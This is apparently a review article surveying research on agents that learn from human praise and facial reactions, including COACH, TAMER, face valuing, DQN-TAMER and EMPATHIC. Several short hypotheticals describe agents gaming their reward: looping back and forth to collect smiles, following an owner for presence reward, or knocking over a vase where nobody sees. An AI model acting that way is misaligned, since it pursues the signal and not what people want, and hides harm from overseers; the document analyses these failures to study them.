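change in policy settings = α × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability) / (the action's probability)

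The gradient is the direction to move the settings to make the action more likely. Dividing by the probability stops the update from favouring actions just because the agent takes them often. Praise of any size makes an action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

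COACH therefore keeps what it has learned when praise fades or the trainer leaves. But it stores this as a policy and has no social reward model, so it can't evaluate a new action without the trainer. If people's feedback really is an advantage, a model that takes only the state and the action as input may be unable to predict it, because the same pair earns +1 in one month and nothing in the next. The model would also need the agent's recent behaviour, or some other estimate of what the observer expects.

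### The robot that unlearned

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. The other two combined separate lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple ones. It tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them.

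They also set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. Suppose TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 is below 5, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If that prediction drops below 3, the robot moves. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

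This is a real flaw in treating praise as a measurement, but the comparison as a whole is weaker evidence about ordinary people. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed to benefit from, including fading praise. One of TAMER's two failures came from a lesson that relied on rewarding a long stretch of past behaviour, but TAMER is designed to apply feedback only to recent behaviour.

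### Can TAMER follow a moving target?

In 2009, Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, though they hadn't tested this. They called the trainer's feedback a moving target and wanted a model that could update after every key press. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain why this could work in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. In any state, the action with the highest advantage also has the highest value. If TAMER's model always matched the current advantage, the action with the highest predicted feedback would therefore be the best one.

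It is hard to keep all the predictions current. The robot waters the fern every day, so its prediction for watering follows the owner's fading praise. It left the can beside the fern only once, months ago, and its prediction for that is still +0.5. If it left the can there today, she would frown and the prediction would drop. Her frowns would therefore correct the mistake after a few lapses while she is at home, but if leaving the can first ranks above watering on the day she goes away, nothing corrects it.

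Experiments with simulated trainers have given mixed results. Shah and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on a ten-by-ten grid, with feedback that followed one of three fixed rules: the task's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, or the advantage. TAMER did badly with the immediate reward, which violates its assumption that the trainer has already thought ahead. It also had difficulty with the advantage, though Shah and colleagues note that it coped well with advantage feedback in simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues. The original version of COACH does not discount later steps, so it can settle on the wrong policy for a task in which early rewards matter more. Shah and colleagues corrected this and proved that the new version converges under all three rules. Ordinary Q-learning also did well under all three on their grid, perhaps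 because simulated trainers never get bored or change the rule halfway.

### Praise as a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), written by several of the researchers behind COACH, makes the broader objection that people use praise to tell a learner something, and that a learner which treats praise as a reward to collect will misread it. A person who praises the robot for walking towards the fern means that it is on the right track, but a reinforcement learning program records that walking towards the fern leads to reward.

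Suppose each step towards the fern earns a smile worth 1, a step back earns nothing, and watering the fern earns 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, watering the fern is worth 1 to a robot standing next to it. Stepping back and forward forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, so the robot never waters the fern. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it with a frown worth −1 for every step back, which would make the loop worth about −0.5, but she would have to notice the problem and keep frowning.

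Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people didn't make that correction. Participants taught a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal. Some of the dogs ran standard reinforcement learning programs and went back along the path to collect praise for walking it again, and the participants kept praising them. This fits with people commenting on each step, not setting up a system of rewards. But learning from praise as reward doesn't always fail. Sophie learned this way, and nearly all her teachers succeeded, so Ho and colleagues overstate the case when they call such attempts "spectacularly disappointing".

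The objection mostly does not apply to TAMER, because TAMER never adds up future smiles. Next to the fern, it predicts 1 for watering and 0 for stepping back, so it waters. The objection applies more directly to an agent that predicts the observer's smiles and maximises their sum, since that agent could run in the same circles after the observer has left the room.

Ho and colleagues argue that human learners treat praise as information, and one of their main reasons is that people keep doing what they were praised for after the teacher has gone. In one of their examples, a student learns to write short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, and goes on writing that way after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. If the praise had been only a reward, the habit should have faded. In another example, a girl whose father praises her for sharing toys may conclude that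 sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, or she may come to value sharing for its own sake and look for ways to share that her father never praised. An agent could do something similar with a learned reward, but it would first have to work out what the praise was for, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge takes inferences about the teacher's mind. Their account also covers only feedback given in order to change behaviour. It excludes an owner's involuntary wince when the robot knocks over a vase, though an agent may still learn from that reaction.

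### What silence means

SABL, an algorithm by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, goes further than TAMER or COACH by treating the trainer's silence as evidence. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind and infers which policy best explains the feedback so far. It also estimates how often that particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

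If a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones, and never praises a wrong action or punishes a correct one, she is silent after 20% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. When correct and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand, an action followed by silence has an 80% chance of being wrong. With a trainer who punishes most mistakes and rarely praises, silence suggests that the action was right. An agent with a model of its trainer's habits can therefore learn from silences that TAMER discards.

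MacGlashan and colleagues object that SABL, like TAMER, assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. If a trainer stops praising good behaviour because she has come to expect it, SABL will treat her silence as disapproval unless it updates its estimate of her feedback habits. The problem is worse when she is absent. Someone who has gone out is silent after every action, right or wrong, so her silence should leave the probability that she wants the fern watered at 50%. A program that still assumes she praises 80% of correct actions would lower that probability each time it watered the fern and got no response.

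## 2016 to 2022: using the face as the training signal

TAMER needs trainers to keep pressing keys for it to learn, and they get tired of doing so. Facial expressions don't take that effort, so between 2016 and 2022 several groups tried to train agents from webcam images of people's faces instead. Some of these systems stop working when the person is out of view, while others can run with nobody present.

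### Agents that need to see a face

Broekens set the value of a smile by hand and suggested letting the robot learn what a smile predicts. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tried this on a simplified problem in controlling artificial arms, choosing a grip that suits an object. In the simulation, the agent picks one of several grips at a starting point, then moves forward a fixed number of steps to grasp the object. When the agent gets it wrong, the user can press a single button, which gives a reward of −5 and sends the agent back to the start. Everything else, including a successful grasp, earns 0.

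The agent's only input is the position of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. It receives no information about the object or its current grip. It uses Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, to learn how much future reward to expect from each action for a given facial expression. If moving forward during a frown usually leads to a button press, that action gets a value of about −5 for that frown. Moving forward during a smile keeps a value near 0, and trying another grip carries no penalty. The agent therefore learned to try one grip after another until the user gave what Veeriah and colleagues call a "go ahead" expression.

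The comparison agent received the identity of the object and the grip but couldn't see the user's face. With only two grips, it learned faster than the face-reading agent because it could memorise the right combinations from the button presses. In a harder test, with five grips and a new object every time, the user pressed the button over 15 grasps an average of 137.4 times for the face-reading agent and 623.6 times for the other.

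That gap probably overstates how much reading the face helps. The right grip was as wide as the object, but the comparison agent received each new object as an unfamiliar label, so it could not learn this rule. An agent that received the widths might have needed few presses. The face-reading agent still needed about nine presses per grasp. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible, so the expressions were explicit feedback.

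Veeriah and colleagues point out that a model like TAMER's needs new feedback whenever the user's wishes change. A frown still means disapproval when the object is new or the user has changed their mind, so the face-reading agent can adapt quickly. Jeya Veeraiah's later thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans*, argues more generally against systems that define the meaning of body language in advance. But the face-reading agent learns nothing about objects. With nobody in front of the camera, it can't tell a good grip from a bad one, even for an object it has grasped many times.

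A tutor robot from the same year also depends on the face, but its designers did define the meaning in advance. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, had a furry robot the size of a teddy bear play a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged three to five. Commercial software estimated two quantities from the child's face: valence, or how pleasant the child's feelings seemed, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The robot's reward was

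reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70 would give the robot a reward of 24 + 42 = 66. After each task in the game, the robot chose one of seven responses, such as an excited cheer, a yawn or no response at all. It learned separately for each child which response earned the most reward. The child's valence and engagement were also part of the robot's state, so the robot needed to see the child's face both to choose an action and to learn from it. This matters less for a tutor than for a plant-watering robot, because a tutor has no work to do when the child is gone.

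The analysis covered 18 of the 34 children, nine with the learning robot and nine with a robot that kept its initial policy. Over two months, average valence rose by 7 points in the first group and fell by 18 in the second, a statistically significant difference. But the learning robot picked its response at random 75% of the time in the first session and 25% in the last five, so the children may simply have enjoyed the variety. The robot also had little influence over engagement, which counted for more than valence in its reward. Of its non-verbal behaviours, only the yawn changed engagement significantly, and the effect was negative. Children learned some Spanish words, but Gordon and colleagues don't report whether those with the learning robot learned more.

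### Predicting key presses from faces

The largest experiment of the period was at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) gave an early account of the results. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes and gave feedback by pressing keys while a camera filmed their face. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also help train the agent, although only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of family or friends in the same room.

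Li and colleagues found that telling people to use their faces made agents trained by female participants perform worse, especially those trained by girls under 13. The researchers had expected posing expressions to distract people from the keys. The leaderboard improved the agents' performance and helped the best trainers most.

For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the same group used the recordings to train a reaction decoder, a neural network, to tell whether a key press was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. The recordings contained about 207,000 key presses. They tested the decoder only on people whose clips were not used in training, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

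| What the visitors had | Presses classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Keys and the instruction to use their faces | 70% |
| Keys and a leaderboard | 73% |
| Keys, the instruction and a leaderboard | 78% |

The decoder did worst on the visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard. Their faces were probably the closest to what a household robot would see. The leaderboard raised accuracy slightly more than the instruction did. Competition seems to have made the whole face livelier, while the instruction mostly affected the mouth.

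The researchers then replayed every training session on a computer. They kept the recorded states and actions but changed the feedback, using the original key presses, the same presses reduced to a plus or a minus, the decoder's predicted plus or minus, or a coin flip. In the first three groups, agents trained on the predictions did only slightly better than agents trained on coin flips. In the group with 78% accuracy, agents trained on the predictions reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the correct signs. Both scores are low, since finishing a level is worth 100 points.

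After a few minutes, many visitors moved on to teaching things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and every kind of agent got worse at the game. Only the agents trained on the original presses recovered. Their labels also included the strength of the feedback, so the researchers suggest training a decoder to predict strength as well as sign.

The decoder's 73% accuracy helped surprisingly little. With enough feedback, random mistakes at that rate would still leave the actions correctly ranked, but fifteen minutes may not have provided enough. The mistakes may also have been concentrated in certain people. If the decoder could hardly read one visitor's face, about half of that visitor's labels would be wrong throughout, and the average accuracy over all visitors would not show this.

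The replay was also easier than real use because the decoder only had to classify faces at moments when the visitor had pressed a key to give feedback. A decoder that ran continuously would have to recognise those moments itself and ignore unrelated expressions, such as a smile at a text message.

### Models that work without a face

A learned model of the trainer's feedback is still available after the trainer leaves, and Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined one with task reward. Their agent has two neural networks. One predicts the trainer's feedback, Ĥ, as in TAMER, and the other learns action values, Q, from the task reward by Q-learning. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

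α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. The weight on the trainer's feedback, α_h, is then multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves in about 6,900 steps and eventually becomes negligible. DQN-TAMER keeps feedback out of the action values, so it doesn't have to correct them when the feedback stops, whereas Broekens's robot added smiles to its food reward and had to unlearn the resulting values once the smiles stopped.

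Arakawa and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer who gave +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 otherwise, sometimes a step or two late and sometimes not at all. The trainer left after 30 attempts at the task. Deep TAMER stopped improving at that point, while DQN-TAMER kept improving in both a maze and a taxi game. Adding the feedback directly to the task reward helped only when the feedback arrived without delay.

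They also trained a small robot car in a physical maze, with a camera on a person's face. A happy expression counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The car learned to navigate the maze even though the decoder got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The demonstration included no comparison, and the car had a task reward to correct it, unlike the agents in the museum replay.

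The trainer's feedback gives DQN-TAMER a head start, but the agent may later stop following the trainer's wishes. Suppose the trainer frowns whenever the car crosses the rug, and the task reward doesn't depend on the rug. The network Ĥ may still predict the frown correctly, but as its weight α_h shrinks, the car goes back to crossing the rug if that is the shorter route. Keeping α_h constant would preserve the trainer's wish, along with any mistakes in Ĥ.

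For some tasks, nobody can write a task reward. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) addresses one of these, improving Sketch RNN, a program that draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things. The program turns a list of 128 numbers that encodes a sketch into a series of pen strokes. In a pilot study with seven people and 30 sketches, higher ratings were associated with contentment and amusement on the viewer's face, and lower ratings with concentration and sadness. The correlations ranged in strength from about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

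The researchers then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches through a web page, and measured each expression against that person's average. They trained one network to predict the reaction from the code of the sketch. A second network learned to alter a random code so that the first would predict more smiling and less frowning. The first network is a social reward model for a one-step task in which the sketch is the action. After training, the program could produce the improved sketches with nobody watching.

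Two double-blind tests compared these sketches with the originals. In the first, with 536 sketches and 76 people, the new sketches prompted significantly more amusement and less sadness, while contentment and concentration shifted in the intended directions but not significantly. In the second, 79 people chose between sketches and preferred the new ones 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. The significance test appears to treat these choices as independent, although each person made nearly 60 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. This is still better evidence than most from the period, because the stated preferences agreed with the facial reactions.

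The method worked even though some smiles were misleading. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. Such smiles have little to do with the particular sketch, so over many viewers they should add noise without favouring one kind of drawing. Viewers also looked sadder as they saw more sketches, which would have mattered more if the program had shown its sketches in order of quality.

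In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) predicted smiles for an agent that chooses a series of actions. Five experienced drivers explored a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them. Their only instruction was to explore, so their smiles were probably spontaneous. A neural network trained on about 64,000 frames learned to predict how likely the driver was to be smiling, given the view ahead.

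The researchers added these predictions to a driving program that imitated a human driver. The program gives each of five steering angles a score. For each angle, the network uses the view in that direction to predict the probability of a smile. The program adds six times that probability to the angle's score, and the car takes the angle with the highest total. The network is a social reward model, but it doesn't quite model an observer's approval, because the drivers were reacting to their own driving and had no agent to judge.

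Zadok and colleagues let the car drive for a total of 2,000 seconds from random starting points, moving it to a new point after each collision. They also tested a reward based on predictions of a driver's fight-or-flight response instead of smiles.

| Driving program | Average seconds before a collision | Area covered per drive (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
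| Imitation only | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |
| Imitation and predicted fight-or-flight response | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |

Zadok and colleagues conclude that the smile reward encourages exploration. The car covered 46% more ground per drive than with imitation alone, but this was because it crashed later, and it covered slightly less ground per second. Perhaps the drivers smiled more on open stretches, and the network learned to recognise open space. The researchers say they weren't modelling why people smile.

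The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers chose the weight of six by running the same kind of driving test with a range of weights, which favours the smile program because plain imitation had no weight to adjust. They also don't report how well the network predicts the smiles of a driver it hasn't seen. A separate limit is that the car never learned from the predicted smiles. Like TAMER, it used them to rank its immediate actions, without adding up the smiles predicted for later steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained to maximise predicted smiles would behave.

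### A reward function designed by hand

Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, went back to fixing the value of expressions in advance. He argues that robots should start with roughly the social perception that evolution gives human infants and learn everything else from experience. His Social Reward Function combines emotion in the face and the voice:

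reward = k_face × (w_face · x_face) + k_voice × (w_voice · x_voice)

Each x is a list of numbers for how strongly the person seems to show each emotion, which existing recognition programs estimate. The designer chooses each w, which lists how good or bad those emotions are, and the two k values, which set how much the face and the voice count. Kingsford's function also includes a reward for a person's presence, on the principle that interaction is good in itself, other things being equal.

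The museum decoder needed about 200,000 labelled reactions, and face valuing needs a user with a button. Kingsford's function needs neither, so a robot could use it with a stranger from the first minute. It also stays the same from one laboratory to the next, so it could serve as a common measure for comparing social robots, as Kingsford proposes, while a decoder that adapts to each user could not.

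The reward function is moderately accurate. On people it hadn't seen in training, the face program named the right emotion 69% of the time, and the voice programs did so only about a third of the time. Kingsford tested the whole function on 437 ten-second YouTube clips, each with a human label for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The function's output had a correlation of 0.49 with the labels, so it accounts for about a quarter of their variation. It did worst on neutral scenes, where it tended to mistake lively speech for anger or fear, as it did with a comedian hosting his podcast. The test shows that the function can roughly separate pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones. COVID restrictions ruled out experiments with robots, so Kingsford did not test whether a robot can learn from it.

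Fixed weights also can't adapt to the person. If the owner frowns when she is concentrating, face valuing could learn from the absence of button presses that her frown is harmless, but Kingsford's function would keep penalizing the robot for it. He discusses a similar case, someone who grimaces during hard exercise and is glad of it afterwards. He answers that if the robot adds up rewards over a long period, the later good moods will outweigh the discomfort. The robot would then have to connect a grimace today with cheerfulness weeks later, which is a much harder credit assignment problem than a delay of half a second. Kingsford leaves open how far a robot could solve it.

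When the owner leaves, the function has no face or voice to score, and the robot also stops receiving the reward for her presence. A plant-watering robot trained on this reward alone might earn more of it by following her around the house than by watering the fern. A social reward model trained on the function's output while she is at home could supply the reward when she goes out, but it would also learn the function's tendency to misclassify animated faces as angry.

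## 2020: EMPATHIC, a decoder trained on unprompted reactions

The museum decoder learned from visitors who were pressing keys to teach an agent. Also in 2020, Cui and colleagues published EMPATHIC, which learns from people who watch an agent without being told to teach, press keys or make faces. Cui and colleagues believe it is the first system to learn from such people. Zadok and colleagues' drivers had not been told to smile either, but they had no agent to judge.

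### A reward function the agent cannot see

Cui and colleagues assume that the observer has a reward function, R^H, that assigns a value to everything the agent does. The agent tries to earn as much as possible under R^H without seeing these values. It sees only the observer's reactions, which can come at any moment, not just once per action. An observation function, Ξ, specifies the probability of each reaction given R^H and what the agent has done.

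In this formulation, a frown is evidence of a bad outcome, not a penalty in itself. If frowns were the penalty, a robot could avoid it by knocking over the vase in an empty room. Under R^H, a broken vase is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, just as a spill is in the framework of Parisi and colleagues.

R^H stays the same over time, but reactions to the same event may change with the observer's expectations. This is consistent with the fading praise in the COACH dispute. However, the decoder that Cui and colleagues built does not account for those expectations.

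Because the agent doesn't know Ξ, EMPATHIC has to learn what reactions mean before the agent can learn from them. First, the researchers record people watching a task whose rewards are already known, and train a reaction decoder on the recordings. The decoder then supplies the missing rewards in a task where the agent has little else to learn from.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

The first stage needs people who want what the researchers' reward function rewards, so Cui and colleagues gave them a financial incentive. The training task was Robotaxi, a computer game in which a yellow bus drives around an 8×8 grid. Driving onto a passenger gives a reward of +6, hitting a roadblock gives −1, and hitting a parked car gives −5. Each object disappears once the bus reaches it, and another of the same kind appears elsewhere.

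Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three runs of 200 steps each. They started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per run to lease a taxi. After each run the experimenters added or removed chips according to the taxi's score, at a dollar per point, and at the end the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card. The three leases used up the $12, so the value of the gift card depended on the taxis' scores. The observers also chose which taxi to lease. This changed only the taxi's appearance, but Cui and colleagues hoped that choosing would make people care more about the result.

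The labels come from the payments. When the taxi hits a parked car, the game logs that the observer lost $5, so −5 becomes the label for the face on the video. Nobody has to press a key or interpret the expression. The method relies on people caring about the money more than anything else in the game, because the label is still −5 if an observer enjoys crashes and grins at one.

The taxi did not learn during the recordings. It picked one kind of object at random, drove to it and picked again. At each step, it had a 10% chance of switching targets. This gave the observers plenty of mistakes to react to. The experimenters told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research, so the reactions count as implicit feedback, although the chips and the choice of taxi were partly meant to elicit them.

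The decoder receives the video but not the game, which lets it work on other tasks and prevents it from learning the game's rewards instead of the observer's reactions. In Robotaxi the object alone determines the reward, so a network that received the map would do best by learning that passengers are worth 6 and ignoring the face.

### How much a face gives away

Before settling on a design, the six researchers tried the decoder's task themselves. Each watched one run per observer, with the observer's face shown beside the map and coloured squares hiding what the objects were, then ranked the three colours by reward.

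They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs (three, for three objects). A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The researchers averaged 0.21, meaning they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. The best of them averaged 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one clearly better than chance after a correction for running six tests. One scored below 0. The faces therefore contain information about the reward, but most of the researchers could hardly extract it, even though they had designed the experiment.

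Two of the researchers then marked seven gestures in the videos without seeing the game: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowning eyebrows, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often about a second and a half later. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with either kind of event. Broekens's robot and Arakawa and colleagues' car both counted a happy face as a reward, which was reasonable when people were using their faces to teach. Doing the same with these observers would have produced mostly noise.

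### From video to a reward

The decoder's input comes from OpenFace 2.0, an existing program that processes 30 video images per second. It estimates the position and angle of the head and the activity of facial action units, which are standard codes for small muscle movements such as raising the outer eyebrow or pulling up the corner of the lips. Because people sit in different places, the system subtracts a running average from the head position and angle. It then applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a movement down into frequencies, to the last 50 frames, so a nod appears as a rhythm in the up-and-down angle.

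To shorten the sequence, the system merges neighbouring frames and keeps the highest value of each feature, so a twitch lasting only a few frames isn't averaged away. For each event, the network receives 13 merged frames starting at the event. The researchers chose this window by trying random settings and keeping the best. Reactions could begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, so a window that starts at the event largely misses anticipatory reactions.

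The network has roughly 100,000 adjustable weights, which is small by current standards but a lot for 17 people's reactions. To make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples, the training program switches off a random 63% of the units in most of the hidden layers at each training step. The network outputs a probability for each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. It handles only the steps on which one of these rewards occurs, not the many on which nothing happens.

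Training reduces a loss with three parts:

loss = reward error + 2 × sign error + gesture error

The reward error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct reward. The sign error is calculated the same way after merging −1 and −5 into a single negative class. Suppose the taxi has hit a roadblock, so the correct reward is −1, and the network gives it a probability of 0.3. If the network puts 0.5 on −5 and 0.2 on +6, the first two parts add up to 1.20 + 2 × 0.22 = 1.65. If it puts 0.2 on −5 and 0.5 on +6, they add up to 1.20 + 2 × 0.69 = 2.59. The network is therefore penalized less for mistaking a small loss for a large one than for mistaking it for a gain.

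The gesture error measures how much the network's predictions differ from the researchers' gesture annotations. Learning to recognise nods and frowns helps the network predict the reward, though it also beat chance without learning gestures.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed as the meaning of people's feedback. None of these models did better on new data than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect the labels caused this, because two neighbouring moments look almost identical on video but can have different advantages. The failure leaves open whether spontaneous reactions follow the advantage.

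### Six possible rankings

One face is weak evidence, so the agent combines many. It can tell which kind of object it has hit, but not what that object is worth to the observer. Three objects and three rewards allow six possible rankings. After each event q with reaction x, the agent updates the probability of each ranking m:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability of ranking m before the event, and P(m | q, x) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the six results to add up to 1. The middle term is the probability that the decoder gives to the reward that ranking m assigns to that object.

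Suppose the taxi hits one object of each kind, and the decoder responds to the observer's face with these invented outputs:

| Object hit | +6 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Roadblock | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Parked car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If all six rankings start with the same probability, the agent only has to multiply three numbers for each ranking and rescale the products. For the true ranking, in the first row below, it multiplies 0.5 for the passenger, 0.4 for the roadblock and 0.5 for the parked car.

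| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.100 | 41% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.060 | 25% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.030 | 12% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.024 | 10% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.016 | 7% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.012 | 5% |

Passengers rank highest with a probability of 66%, although none of the decoder's probabilities exceeded 50%. A second passenger with the same reaction would raise this to 79%. That second reaction would not help the agent decide which of the two penalties is worse, because only reactions to roadblocks and parked cars provide evidence about that. The two penalties are also the hardest outcomes for the decoder to tell apart, since observers reacted similarly to losing $1 and losing $5. Cui and colleagues tested different starting beliefs on recorded reactions, and the hardest to correct put 90% on the ranking with the two penalties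 swapped.

The proof of the formula assumes that a reaction without its object gives no information about which ranking is true. This holds if the taxi hits all three kinds of object equally often, which should be roughly true in the recordings because it chooses its targets at random. Multiplying the decoder's outputs also treats each reaction as independent evidence, so a decoder that misreads rueful smiles at parked cars will make the agent more and more certain of the wrong ranking.

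### New people or a new task

Cui and colleagues set aside one of each observer's three runs for testing. On these runs, the decoder ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024, where p is the probability of doing at least this well by luck). But it had trained on other runs by the same 17 people, so the result shows only that it can read the reactions of people it has already seen. In a further check, on runs the researchers had tried to read themselves, the decoder mostly had trouble with the same observers as they did, perhaps because some people's faces reveal very little.

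A live test used ten new observers. Because the pandemic had closed the laboratory, the researchers recruited friends, who watched at home, unpaid, and had not driven the taxi themselves beforehand. After each event, the taxi updated its six probabilities and planned a route for the most likely ranking. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the ranking it considered most likely at the end was one that leads to optimal driving. If that means either of the two rankings with passengers first, a random guess would succeed a third of the time, and seven or more successes out of ten would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

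This is reasonable evidence that the decoder works on people it hasn't seen, but ten sessions are too few to show how often. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent ended up nearly certain that passengers were best in only three of the sessions. Cui and colleagues suspect that paying the observers would have improved the results. But the observers were friends who may have wanted the demonstration to succeed, so the results could also overstate how well the decoder works.

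The researchers also tested the decoder on a different task, in which a robot arm sorted aluminium cans into a recycling bin. The reward was +2 for recycling a can and −1 for putting anything else in the bin. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of eight prepared movement sequences, again with money at stake. The researchers retrained the decoder to predict only whether an event was good or bad, and averaged its output over each sequence, because people react to the arm picking up a bottle rather than to each of its 40 motor commands per second.

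The decoder's ranking of the eight sequences, averaged over the observers, agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The scores ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163. If they were read as probabilities, they would mean that every sequence was probably bad, so only their order is informative. The ranking also pooled the reactions of 14 people, whereas a household robot may have only one owner to watch.

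Cui and colleagues tested the decoder on new people in the live test and on a new task in the sorting test, but they did not test both changes together. A robot that arrives in somebody's home faces both at once.

### What remains when the observer leaves

After the observer leaves, the decoder has no facial reactions to interpret, but the agent keeps its six probabilities and can still plan routes for the most likely ranking, even on a new map. The ranking is in effect a very small social reward model that takes the object the taxi hits as input and outputs the value the observer would give it.

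Extinction is not a danger as long as the agent doesn't update its belief after an event without a reaction. The program would have to enforce this, which it could do by checking whether OpenFace has found a face. Otherwise, the decoder would still output three probabilities when no observer is present, and these would shift the agent's belief for no reason.

The model can be this small because Cui and colleagues chose in advance which three kinds of object matter and which three values they can have. Ten kinds of object with ten different values could be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and a kitchen contains more than ten kinds of object that a robot can affect.

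In three of the ten live sessions, the ranking rated most likely at the end was wrong. If the observer had then left, the taxi would have kept pursuing the wrong objects, with no further reactions to correct it. The taxi's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but in the live test it acted on the most likely ranking however uncertain it was.

### What people leak while they are busy

Nobody appears to have published a replication of EMPATHIC by October 2026, although its recordings are public. Later researchers have mostly collected new reactions in other settings, partly because EMPATHIC's observers had nothing to do but watch, whereas the owner of a household robot will usually be busy. Candon's Yale dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), studies people who play or work alongside an agent and describes their reactions while doing so as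 signals that they "leak".

Part of the dissertation comes from an online experiment first published in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Each participant played two rounds of the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner while a webcam filmed them. In one round the partner came over to help while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it came only after clearing its own side. Of the 194 players in the analysis, 60% preferred the later help, 26% preferred the earlier help and 14% had no preference.

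The researchers trained several standard programs to predict this preference and scored them with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more members of each group and raises fewer false alarms. Guessing in proportion to the group sizes scored 0.33. The best support vector machine scored 0.50 with the players' survey answers, 0.56 with their facial and head movements added, and 0.60 with data from the game as well. Adding the facial and head movements slightly improved two other types of program and made a fourth worse.

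These gains are less secure than they look, because Candon and colleagues report the best score for each set of inputs and tried many ways of summarising the faces. The programs with faces therefore had more chances to score well by luck. The survey also asked the players how much they liked each partner's behaviour, which is close to asking for the answer, so the study measures what faces add to a questionnaire, not what a robot could learn from faces alone. Still, the programs predicted a considered choice between two behaviours, which is closer to what an owner wants than a momentary gain or loss.

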